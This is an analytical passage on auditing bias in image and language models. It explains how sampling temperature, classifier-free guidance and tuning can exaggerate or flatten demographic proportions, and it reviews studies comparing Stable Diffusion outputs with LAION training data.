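After averaging, the base models divided their answers almost evenly on every question, whatever their size or training data. An even split is about right for sex but badly wrong for births, since most people report not giving birth in the past year. Tuned models' answers varied more between questions but still didn't resemble the census. GPT-4's answers were the closest, but they were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

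A model that divides its answers evenly will appear closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose a question has two answers and the model gives each a probability of 50%. A group split 55 to 45 gets a closeness score of 0.95, and a group split 90 to 10 gets 0.60. The model would seem to represent the first group much better, even if members of the second had written all its training text.

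This pattern also appeared on the questions Santurkar and colleagues used. People with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly spread answers in their categories. People aged 65 and over and widowed people, whom Santurkar and colleagues had found to be poorly represented, had the least evenly spread answers in theirs. We can therefore explain the base models' apparent closeness to certain groups without assuming anything about who wrote their training text.

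Santurkar and colleagues checked that their results held when they changed the order of the answers. The check was sensible but doesn't address this problem, because a model whose answers are evenly divided looks close to evenly divided groups in any order.

The criticism is less convincing for some tuned models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically gave one answer a probability above 99%, and on contentious topics its answers resembled the majority views of liberals and moderates. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the order of the answers could cause the shift towards liberal groups after tuning. A preference for one letter could produce such one-sided answers, but they would match liberals' views only if the surveys tended to list those views under that letter. The criticism also concerns only multiple-choice questions. A model's training text may still influence the opinions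 in its longer answers, which neither study measured.

Similar reasoning is still common for countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which models' survey answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland, and furthest from those in Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh. It notes that the last four have little presence in English-language training text. This may well contribute to the gap, but it doesn't obviously explain why Spanish-speaking Chile is among the closest. A first check would be whether Chileans' answers are unusually even.

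### Are outputs still evidence?

One could reply that outputs depend partly on the data, so they must be evidence about it. That is true, and Bayes' rule shows how far it goes. For two rival histories, A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the outputs under A / probability of the outputs under B)

In the earlier audit, 40 of 400 pictures of engineers showed women. If the model copied the proportion in data with 10% women, each picture had a 10% chance of showing a woman. If it squared the odds in data with 25% women, the chance was also 10%. The probability of getting exactly 40 women is about 6.6% under both histories, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds of one history against the other. An auditor who thought the first history three times as likely as the second should still think so after a million pictures.

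The same 40 women are strong evidence against some other histories. They are more than two million times as likely under either of these two as they would be if the model had copied data with 20% women. What the outputs test is a combination of data and process. Here are the shares of women that four such combinations would produce:

| Women in the training data | If the model copies the share | If the model squares the odds |
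|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 25% | 10% |

Forty women in 400 pictures effectively rule out the combinations that produce 1% and 25%, and leave the other two. Suppose an auditor initially gives each value of D a 50% chance and thinks copying is four times as likely as squaring, whatever the value of D. After seeing the pictures, the auditor raises the probability that D is 10% from 50% to 80%. A second auditor, who thinks squaring is four times as likely as copying, lowers it from 50% to 20%. Both reason correctly from the same pictures, but they move in opposite directions because they started with different beliefs about the process.

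Auditing more occupations doesn't remove the difficulty, because each one adds an unknown D along with its measured Q. With 41 occupations there are 41 measurements and at least 42 unknowns, which are the 41 shares in the training data and whatever the model did to them. An auditor can find a value of D that fits each occupation perfectly whether they assume the model squared the odds or copied the shares faithfully.

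A wider audit can still rule out some explanations of a model's outputs. If software added "woman" to 16% of all requests for workers and the model followed the instruction, women would make up at least 16% of the outputs for every occupation. Finding that only 3% of the electricians were women would rule this out. The software could still be adding the word only for certain occupations, or only for certain wordings, as seems to have happened with DALL·E 3.

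Outputs also contain patterns that a single percentage doesn't capture. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers with people's answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Some models were further trained on Reddit posts from particular groups, such as Germans or conservatives, while another was only instructed to answer as a member of the group. The further-trained models came closer to people's answers on individual questions. The instructed model was slightly better at reproducing how answers to different questions rise and fall together across groups, but neither approach did this well.

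A match on separate questions is therefore weak evidence that a model learned from a representative sample. Checking the connections between answers is a harder test. If a model fails it, the connections may have been missing from the data, or the model may have lost them.

Evidence can distinguish between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. In July 2022, generating more pictures of diverse firefighters couldn't show whether OpenAI had changed DALL·E 2 itself or was adding words to users' requests, since either change would produce them. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research got more useful evidence when he asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and received a picture of a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated pictures rarely contain coherent text unless the request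 includes it. If such a picture were 100 times as likely with an added word as without one (an invented figure), someone who had put the odds of added words at 1 to 4 should move to 25 to 1. Researchers can design other experiments whose likely results differ between the explanations, but repeating an ordinary request doesn't provide this kind of evidence.

When rival explanations predict the same outputs, we have to use background knowledge to choose between them. Faithful copying is the simplest explanation, and it is a reasonable starting assumption for an untuned base model, although sampling settings matter even there. It is a poor starting assumption for a commercial product, because companies have reported filtering, reweighting, tuning and rewriting.

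Knowing what the training data probably contained also helps. Guilbeault and colleagues found a slight excess of men in online photographs, which makes a D below 20% somewhat more likely than one above it. But their finding is an average over hundreds of occupations, so D could still be 25% for engineers.

Companies' descriptions of their training data may add little. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) lists public internet material, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. It mentions filtering for quality and safety but gives no demographic figures for the training data or the outputs. An auditor who found that 10% of the engineers in this model's images were women would have to rely largely on what is known about other models to choose between the two histories.

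## How can a model exaggerate what its data contains?

A model can exaggerate its data because learning how common something is and reproducing it are separate steps. A setting or a later stage of training can change the proportions the model learned. Some changes favour whatever is common in a group, while others favour whatever sets the group apart, even if it is rare. Economists have proposed a formula for how people exaggerate the differences between groups, and nearly the same formula appears in image generation.

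### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, yet red hair is part of the stereotype of the Irish. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people have accurate information about a group stored in memory, but the traits that distinguish the group from others come to mind first, so people give those traits too much weight.

The weight depends on the likelihood ratio, which is a trait's share in the group divided by its share in a comparison group. In one version of the theory,

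imagined share ∝ true share × (share in the group / share in the comparison group)^θ

The sign ∝ means the results must still be rescaled to add up to 100%. The number θ is the strength of the exaggeration. When θ is zero, the person's idea of the group is accurate.

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, put the share of red-haired people worldwide at less than 2%. If it is 2% outside the group and θ is 1, the calculation is:

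- Red hair: 0.10 × (0.10/0.02) = 0.50
- Other hair: 0.90 × (0.90/0.98) = 0.83

Red hair's imagined share is therefore 0.50/(0.50 + 0.83), or about 38%. With θ at 2 it would be 77%.

The result depends on the comparison group. If 10% of the comparison group also had red hair, the ratio would be 1 and the imagined share would stay at 10%. Bordalo and colleagues suggest that people are more likely to think of the Irish as Catholic than as red-haired when comparing them with the Scots.

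A stereotype of this kind has what psychologists call a kernel of truth, since it exaggerates a real difference, but it can still be badly wrong about what most of the group is like. Florida has an unusually high share of residents over 65, so people think of Floridians as elderly, but only about 17% of them are that old.

Bordalo and colleagues used cartoon children in coloured T-shirts to test the effect of the comparison group. The 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at 25 girls, 13 in purple shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. The girls' shirts were the same in both conditions. Some participants saw boys wearing the same mix of colours, while others saw boys in blue instead of green, so only girls wore green. The researchers varied which colours they used in each role. The share of participants who mistook a group's less common colour for its most common one rose from 35% to 46%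 when only that group wore it.

Their experiments of this type gave less consistent results. The effect went in the predicted direction in eight of 11 samples and was clearer for simple categories such as colours than for traits with a natural order.

### Guidance and temperature

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. At each step, the program predicts the picture twice, once with the user's prompt and once without it. It then moves from the prediction made without the prompt towards the one made with it, and usually past it. This technique is called classifier-free guidance, and a setting, w, controls how far the program moves. At w = 1 it stops at the prediction made with the prompt, and at w = 2 it moves twice as far.

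Let p(x|c) be the probability of a picture x given the prompt c, and p(x) its probability without a prompt. Guidance aims at a distribution proportional to

p(x|c) × [p(x|c)/p(x)]^(w − 1)

*Diffusion Sampling Path Tells More* (2025) gives an equivalent formula in logarithms, and *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance as reweighting by a likelihood ratio. The expression has the same form as the formula in the theory of stereotypes, with w − 1 in place of θ and all the model's pictures in place of the comparison group. Suppose a model has learned that 10% of Irish people in pictures have red hair, compared with 2% of all people in pictures. If guidance reached its target exactly, and the pictures did not differ in any other relevant way, the share of Irish people shown with red hair would rise to 38% at w = 2 and 77% at w = 3.

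Language models usually have a different setting, called temperature. They assign a probability to each possible next word. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 squares them before rescaling. For a two-way choice, this also squares the odds, which turned 25% women into 10% in the earlier example. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always picks the most likely word.

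Low temperature favours whatever is common in the group, regardless of how common it is elsewhere. The table compares the two settings for four traits, using invented shares and assuming that both follow their formulas exactly.

| Trait | Share in the group | Share among all people shown | At temperature 0.5 | At guidance w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red hair, among Irish people | 10% | 2% | 1% | 38% |
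| A hard hat, among engineers | 30% | 2% | 16% | 90% |
| Being a woman, among engineers | 10% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Being right-handed, among engineers | 90% | 90% | 99% | 90% |

Low temperature and guidance have opposite effects on hard hats. Most engineers in this example don't wear one, so a low temperature makes hard hats rarer. But engineers wear them far more often than other people do, so guidance puts them on nearly every engineer. The two settings have the same effect on the share of women, because women are half of all people shown, so comparing engineers with everyone else adds nothing. This means an auditor can't use the share of women in the outputs to tell which kind of distortion took place, but might be able to use the share of hard hats.

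Temperature also applies to words rather than to kinds of people, so lowering it can shrink a majority that is described by more than one word. Suppose the next word in a description of a worker is "man" with a probability of 40%, "woman" with 30% and "female" with 30%. At a temperature of 1, 60% of the workers are women. At 0.5 the share falls to 53%, and near zero it approaches 0%, because "man" is the most likely single word.

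### What guidance does in real image models

Image generators follow the guidance formula only roughly. To reach the target exactly, they would have to combine the two distributions and then add noise, but they combine two distributions that already contain noise, which gives a different result. *What does guidance do?* (2024) describes an example by Bradley and Nakkiran in which guided sampling provably misses the target even though the target is an ordinary bell curve.

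Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out what guidance produces instead under certain assumptions. They treat the pictures for a prompt as several distinct clusters, and the pictures without a prompt as one broad cloud, because models tend to produce poor pictures when they have no prompt. Under these assumptions guidance has two effects:

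- Whatever makes each cluster different from the average picture grows in proportion to w.
- The pictures crowd around the one that the model would produce if it started from no noise at all.

They looked for both effects in Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the newer FLUX-Klein-9B, and in models they trained themselves. As predicted, stronger guidance moved the pictures further in the directions that distinguished each cluster and had no net effect in randomly chosen directions. This supports the idea that guidance exaggerates distinctive features, although the experiments didn't measure gender or any other demographic trait.

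*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) measured how much the share of women in generated faces for 33 occupations changed across five guidance settings. Even within the recommended range of 3 to 5, ordinary guidance gave extreme results for some occupations. Most of the change came at lower settings, as the formula predicts. For example, if women are 30% of an occupation and half of all people shown, their share would fall to 7% at w = 3 and 1% at w = 5.

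*Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that a method that reduces bias at one guidance setting may not do so at another, and recommends that auditors test several settings. Auditors of commercial image generators often can't see or change this setting.

### Exaggerated political parties

The theory of stereotypes also makes a prediction about averages, which is easier to test on language models. For two groups that are fairly similar, Bordalo and colleagues derive the approximation

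predicted mean = (1 + g) × own mean − g × other group's mean

Here g is the strength of the exaggeration. At g = 0 the prediction is accurate, and at g = 1 the predicted mean is twice as far from the other group's mean as the true mean is. Bordalo and colleagues compared Americans' beliefs about liberals and conservatives with those groups' own answers, and found that people overestimated the difference between the groups in 109 of 111 cases.

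Jeoung and colleagues applied the formula to six language models from 2023 and 2024. They asked each model to place the Democratic and Republican parties on scales from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters, and repeated each question 20 times. On the health insurance scale, 1 meant a government plan and 7 meant private insurance. People who identified as Republicans placed themselves at 4.9 on average, and Democrats at 3.1. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, which gives a g of 1.11, since 2.11 × 4.9 − 1.11 × 3.1 = 6.9. Survey respondents placed the party at 5.13, which gives a g of 0.13.

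The same g doesn't fit both parties. With a g of 1.11, the formula would put the Democrats at 1.1, but GPT-3.5 put them at 2.3.

Across ten topics, the average g was between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models and 0.44 for people. A single topic can distort these averages, because g becomes very large when the two parties barely differ. On women's rights, Republicans and Democrats were only about 0.3 points apart, so people's g was 3.26 even though they placed the Republican Party less than one point too high. Without that topic, the human average falls to 0.13, but the averages for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are still about 1.0 and 1.5, so these two models still exaggerate more than people do.

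The cause of the exaggeration is less clear. The models were asked where a party stands, but the benchmark is its supporters' views, which may be less extreme than the party's platform. Human respondents faced the same mismatch, so they are a fairer comparison. But the survey answers also seem to combine several decades, while the questions to the models named no year. If the parties have moved apart over time, a model that accurately described today's parties would appear to exaggerate.

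The models may also have learned the exaggeration from people. Opponents and journalists write much of the text about a party, just as sighted people write much of the text about blindness. A model that reproduced such text faithfully would exaggerate the views of the party's supporters even if it added nothing to what its training data contained. Jeoung and colleagues measured the gap between Q and P, but not between Q and D.

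The results for Llama 2 suggest that at least some of the exaggeration was there before post-training. On health insurance, the base and tuned models both put Republicans at 7. The base model put Democrats at 1, even further from Democrats' own average than the tuned model's 3.

### Training towards a single answer

A model's own distortion is easiest to isolate when the prompt gives the right proportions, because the correct answer then doesn't depend on the training data. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) sent GPT-4o the same request 200 times, telling it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It always answered A. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of its answers. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 about half the time.

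The researchers tested OLMo-2, a language model whose developers released a version from each stage of training, to find out when this problem arises. They used five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. They measured error as the total variation distance, which is the fraction of answers that would have to change to match the target.

| Version of OLMo-2 | What the stage adds | Average error |
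|---|---|---|
| Base model | Training on a large body of text | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Training on example answers | 0.321 |
| Preference optimisation | Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for answers that a program can verify | 0.442 |

Three other model families, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, also had larger average errors after tuning. Additional training alone doesn't seem to be the cause. A version of Qwen2.5 with much more training on computer code, but no tuning on instructions, had an error of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the tuned version.

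Jang and colleagues also took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The error grew as they added more, and kept growing when they went 25% beyond the tuned version. This is good evidence that tuning makes models worse at following a stated distribution. However, the base models were also poor at it, and on one task the tuned Llama model matched the 70/30 target better than its base model did. These comparisons used fairly small models, because companies seldom release the base versions of their largest ones.

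Tuning can make a model exaggerate what its data contains because it usually rewards one answer at a time. Suppose graders score a description of a male engineer at 0.51 and one of a female engineer at 0.49. A model that alternates between them scores 0.50 on average, while a model that always describes a man scores 0.51. Unless training is constrained, it will eliminate the descriptions of women, even though the graders had almost no preference.

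Developers commonly do hold it back, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that people who grade answers also prefer typical text, simply because it is familiar, and that this preference reduces variety even when there is a penalty. The standard result for this kind of training is that

tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(score/β)

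where β is the strength of the penalty. If part of the score is α times the logarithm of the base probability, so that more typical answers score higher, and the answers are otherwise equally good, this becomes

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, tuning squares the odds, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 would.

A preference for typical text may explain part of what Jang and colleagues found, but not all of it. In OLMo-2, training on example answers added 0.085 to the error before the preference stage added another 0.090. The tuned Mistral model also had a much larger error than its base model (0.45 against 0.20), although its developers describe a process without reinforcement learning from human ratings.

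If tuning had only squared the odds, a temperature of 2 would reverse the effect. But for some targets, GPT-4o's most likely answer was more than a million times as likely as the next one. Turning those odds into 70 to 30 would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

### Describing a distribution and producing it

When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the 70/30 distribution, it gave the correct proportions, even though it had failed to produce them. It may have only copied the figures from the prompt, so they also tested it on 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys without telling it how people had answered.

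GPT-4o answered each survey question as 100 personas, each defined by race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 compared with the real survey results. When researchers instead asked the model once per question to estimate how the whole population would answer, the error was 0.22. Matching the personas to the actual respondents didn't reduce the persona method's error.

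When the researchers repeated some of the questions 50 times, 57% of the combinations of persona and question produced the same answer every time. A real person would often repeat an answer too, so this isn't necessarily a fault. But each persona has only six traits, and a model that always gives the same answer for a persona leaves out the disagreement among people who share all six.

Across questions, the correlation between GPT-4o's error in describing public opinion and its personas' error was almost exactly zero. This suggests that the personas' error didn't come mainly from a lack of knowledge about public opinion.

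*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) had earlier found the same gap in other models. The study asked models to estimate the opinions of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a particular country, and compared three ways of getting a distribution from them. GPT-4's error was 0.229 when it gave percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the distribution was read from the probability it gave each option as its next word. Guessing that every option was equally popular was more accurate than using those probabilities, with an error of 0.363.

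Adjusting the temperature roughly halved the error of GPT-4's word probabilities, to 0.273. The same adjustment reduced Llama 3 70B's error only from 0.495 to 0.469. So much of GPT-4's error was excessive confidence in one option, while Llama's word probabilities were also wrong in ways that temperature couldn't correct.

A model may describe a group well but produce outputs that don't match its description. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from particular countries. For an average of 37% of the questions, the answer a model described as most popular was not the one it was most likely to give. With six models and three other question sets, this happened about 28% of the time.

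The descriptions matched people's opinions better than the probabilities of the models' own answers did, mainly because the descriptions were more spread out. On a scale where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer and 1 means an even split, the human answers averaged 0.77, the descriptions between 0.83 and 0.87, and the probabilities between 0.17 and 0.51. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the most popular answer.

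The descriptions were a little too even, which can produce misleading matches like those Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. Before Liu and colleagues told OLMo-3.1 to answer as people from a particular country, the opinions it described seemed closer to Mongolians' than to almost any other nationality's. It had seen hardly any Mongolian text, but Mongolians' answers were unusually evenly divided. For the same reason, a model's statement that 20% of engineers are women would be weak evidence of the share of women among engineers in its training data, and might not predict how often the model describes an engineer as a woman.

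### Losing variety without stereotyping

A model loses variety when its outputs are more alike than the examples it learned from. This often happens together with stereotyping, as when women make up 10% of the engineers in the training data but 1% of those in the outputs, though either can happen without the other.

Stereotyping can even increase variety. If 10% of the Irish people in an accurate set of pictures have red hair, two pictures chosen at random will differ on this trait 18% of the time. If guidance raises the share to 38%, they will differ 47% of the time.

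A model can lose variety even when there is no group to stereotype, as GPT-4o does when it favours the number 42. Pfrommer and colleagues found another example in image models. They chose prompts that split the pictures almost evenly between two versions at w = 1, such as subjects facing left or right, or flowers of two colours. They then generated pictures from the same 512 random starting points with stronger guidance. One version became more common, though the other didn't disappear. They could usually predict which version would become more common by generating a picture from noise whose coarse structure had been removed, which approximates starting from no noise.

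The guidance formula alone doesn't explain why a trait would shift if it is evenly divided both for a given prompt and among all pictures. If the same drift affects people, a model could draw mostly men or mostly women for an occupation that was evenly mixed in its data. This might look like a stereotype, but the sampling process would have caused it. Nobody has shown this for gender, as Pfrommer and colleagues didn't test pictures of people for it.

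Restoring variety doesn't necessarily remove a stereotype. When Jeoung and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 0 to 2, its placements of the political parties became more varied, but on average it put Democrats about 1.4 points too low and Republicans about 0.5 points too high, almost the same as before.

Some measures of stereotyping don't separate the two problems. To test whether warning a model about stereotypes would help, Jeoung and colleagues used a score based on the ratio of how often the model gives an answer for one party to how often it gives that answer for the other. The score divides this ratio by the share of the first party's supporters who chose the answer. A model that always put Republicans at 5 and Democrats at 3 on health insurance would be almost exactly right about the averages, but its ratio would be as high as 20 repetitions allow because it never gave the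 same answer for both parties. Prompts that only made the answers more varied would lower the score, so the improvements the researchers report for most models may not be reductions in stereotyping.

In the personas that van der Linden and colleagues collected, some models usually gave every worker in an occupation the same gender. A low temperature, or training that rewards a single answer, could explain this if the data had contained a modest majority of that gender. Neither explains as easily the cases in which the personas' majority gender was the opposite of the real one. Raising the odds to a power makes a majority larger, but it can't turn a minority into a majority unless the majority's share is split between different words. In those cases, the training data may already have had the wrong majority, or post-training may have favoured the other gender for a reason unrelated to how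 common it was.

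## What has been found where the training data is open?

When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can measure D and compare it with Q. The most studied examples come from LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web images used to train early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion. Even with open data, researchers must decide which of the billions of examples are relevant to a request. For Stable Diffusion, that decision accounts for most of the exaggeration seen in a simple comparison.

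### Stable Diffusion and its training pictures

Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion captioned pictures. For each of 62 occupations, they used four prompts that did not mention gender. These asked for a photo of the worker's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the worker smiling and one of the worker at work. Each version produced 124,000 pictures, 500 for each occupation and prompt. To measure D, the researchers randomly picked 500 training pictures per occupation from those whose captions mentioned it. Software labelled the faces in both sets. In a check of 200 pictures, its labels matched the majority view of human judges 98% of the time.

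Their measure, with both shares in percent, is

amplification = |Q − 50| − |D − 50|

Amplification is positive when the outputs are further from an even split than the training data. If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the outputs, the distances from an even split are 25 and 40 points, so amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The same calculation works for occupations with a female majority. Women were 88.8% of the nurses in the training pictures and all of the nurses that version 1.4 generated, so amplification was 50 − 38.8 = 11.2 points.

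For both versions, amplification averaged about 12 points across occupations and prompts. To make the training pictures more comparable with the prompts, the researchers then dropped captions that stated a gender and used a language program to find the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt.

| Training pictures used to measure D | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
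| Any caption that mentions the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The outputs are the same in every row. Changing only the training pictures removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification.

The word "president" shows why similar captions matter. Many captions containing it were about the president of a company, a charity or a sports organisation, but the model treated "a photo of the face of a president" as a prompt for a head of state. The captions closest to the prompt were mostly paired with portraits of world leaders.

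Seshadri and colleagues also used the original training captions as prompts. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points. Part of this drop was almost automatic, because when a caption stated a gender, the model drew that gender 98% of the time. For captions that didn't state a gender, amplification averaged 2.05 points, which is still small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why captions matter

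People who write captions seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among the training pictures of mechanics, captions stated a gender for 68% of those that showed women and 30% of those that showed men. Seshadri and colleagues counted words such as "female", pronouns and gendered first names as stating a gender.

Women were 17.6% of the mechanics in the training pictures, or 176 women to 824 men in every 1,000. Excluding pictures whose captions state a gender would leave about 56 women and 577 men. Women's share would fall to 9% without any change to the model or the pictures themselves.

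The engineers follow the same pattern. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions stated a gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't, which gives 25% overall if the two groups are equally large.

D therefore depends on which examples match the request. The 25% describes how the whole collection depicts engineers, while the 10% is closer to what the model is trained to produce for "a photo of an engineer", since it learns to fit each picture to its own caption. A model that learned this perfectly would draw women 10% of the time for that request, and draw a woman whenever a user asked for a female engineer. Its users would see fewer women than the collection contains because of how people write captions, which is part of the sampling process.

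A model may accurately reproduce the pattern in its captions and still fail to learn from pictures captioned "female engineer" that engineers can be women. It is reasonable to think developers should aim for a model that does learn this, since those pictures still show engineers.

### What matching leaves unexplained

The remaining amplification varied a lot between prompts. In version 1.4, with both restrictions, it was 1.1 points for a photo of the worker's face but 8.7 points for a portrait photo. It was not significantly different from zero for the face and smiling prompts, but it was for the other two.

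Averages also hide occupations in which the model seems to have exaggerated a great deal. Women were 10% of the engineers in the matched captions, but in the paper's detailed results they were between 0% and 2.6% of the outputs for seven of the eight combinations of version and prompt. Only the eighth produced about 10%, the output figure that makes engineers look like a case of faithful copying. The result for programmers is even harder to explain by matching. Women were 23% of programmers in the unrestricted training sample but at most 1% in the outputs for every prompt and version. Captions could account for that only if the images whose captions didn't state a gender showed almost no women programmers.

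The measure also leaves out occupations in which the majority gender changed between the data and the outputs. For version 1.4 and the face prompt, this excludes 14 of the 62 occupations. Women were 30% of the surgeons in the training pictures but 82.5% in the outputs, while their share of supervisors fell from 65% to 18%. In the 14 excluded occupations, the outputs differed from the unrestricted training sample by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 12 in the other 48. Better matching might shrink these gaps too, but low average amplification still doesn't mean that the model reproduced the gender proportions in its training data.

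Some of the remaining gap could come from the unreleased training data of CLIP, a separate model. Stable Diffusion uses part of CLIP to process prompts, and Seshadri and colleagues had no way to isolate its effect.

The size of the gap also depends on the settings. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for portrait photos of lawyers and varied the number of steps it used to remove noise from each picture. The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women were about four times as common at one extreme as at the other, with the same model and training data. The researchers didn't estimate D for lawyers because the mismatch between captions and prompts would have made it too complicated. In small models they trained on pictures with known shares, an imbalance could become smaller than in the data under weak guidance and larger under strong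 guidance.

The earlier study *Fair Diffusion* (2023), by Felix Friedrich and colleagues, examined 1.83 million occupation pictures from LAION-5B, selected by how closely the picture, rather than its caption, matched the prompt. Seshadri and colleagues report that it found Stable Diffusion amplified the imbalance. But this method can still count a picture captioned "female engineer", so it doesn't show what the model learned for the prompt "engineer" alone.

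Zhang and colleagues trained image models on labelled photographs of celebrities and clothes, without captions or prompts, and ran them without guidance. For clear-cut traits, the average gap between data and outputs was 0.7 percentage points for faces and 1.0 for clothes. For traits that come in degrees, it was 3.3 and 4.7 points, partly because many pictures lay close to the classifier's dividing line, where a slight change can switch the label. The researchers averaged the gaps regardless of direction, so the results don't show how often the models exaggerated a majority. But the small gaps suggest that learning from pictures need not distort their proportions much, and that prompts and guidance may cause a good part of the distortion seen in other models.

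### What LAION contains

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in an earlier LAION dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures. Their copy, from September 2022, contained about nine-tenths of the original. A detection program drew 277 million boxes around people, and the researchers kept the 200 million that were large enough to judge. Three AI models labelled a sample of these boxes, and the researchers used the cases where the models agreed to train a classifier for the rest.

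About 42% of the boxes showed men, 35% showed women, and the rest were unclear or mixed. Men were therefore 55% of the boxes labeled as either men or women. The classifier labeled more than half of all boxes as having no clear indication of race or ethnicity. White people were about 28% of all boxes, which was more than half of those assigned to a group and roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people.

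Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) analysed 79,902 faces from that dataset with two labelling programs. One classified 57% to 61% of the faces as male, and the other more than 70%. The sampling error was about half a percentage point, so nearly all of that difference comes from the labels. If a researcher used one program for the training data and the other for the outputs, a model that copied its data exactly could appear to amplify the male majority by ten percentage points. Both programs classified between 50% and 60% of the faces as White.

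Women in the dataset also tended to be younger than men. In the first program's results, women were overrepresented below the age of 30 and men above it. In the second program's results, the dividing line was 40. Guilbeault and colleagues had found a similar age gap in online images, and here it appears in data that developers have used for training.

Even open data can become harder to inspect. LAION distributes links to pictures rather than the pictures, and Dominguez-Catena and colleagues could download only 46% of their sample. They also had to use a cleaned version from 2024, because LAION had withdrawn the original after other researchers found harmful content. The data researchers can examine now therefore differs somewhat from the data Stable Diffusion learned from.

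Girrbach and colleagues also looked for captions that contained any of 63 words related to crime. They compared the people in those pictures with the people in the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in its share when the caption contains a crime word |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
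| East Asian | −22% |

These changes are relative, so an increase of 206% means the Middle Eastern share roughly tripled. A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a lawyer or an actor, so the table does not measure who commits crimes. It does show that a model could learn to associate these groups with crime from its training data alone.

### How to read the linear fit

Girrbach and colleagues then tested how well the data predicts the outputs. They started with a long list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept those that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each category, they took the training pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men. D was the share of these pictures that showed women. They calculated Q from 100 single-person pictures per category from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and another 100 from version 1.4.

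A straight line predicting Q from D explained 64% of the variation between categories (R² = 0.64) for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. The researchers ran a similar test on versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M itself, measuring whether CLIP placed a category's name closer to pictures of women or of men. For one of these versions, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test pictures. The researchers summarize their results by saying that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

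R² measures only how closely the results follow a line, and the line can have any slope or height. This result therefore doesn't show that the data causes 60% to 70% of the bias and the model adds the rest. The table compares three imaginary models.

| Women in the training data | Model copies its data | Model squares the odds | Model always draws 15 points fewer women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 6% | 5% |
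| 40% | 40% | 31% | 25% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 45% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 65% |
| **Variation explained (R²)** | **100%** | **99%** | **100%** |

The second model exaggerates every majority and the third underrepresents women in every category, yet a straight line fits both almost perfectly. A high R² therefore doesn't rule out strong amplification. To detect it, we also need the line's slope and height.

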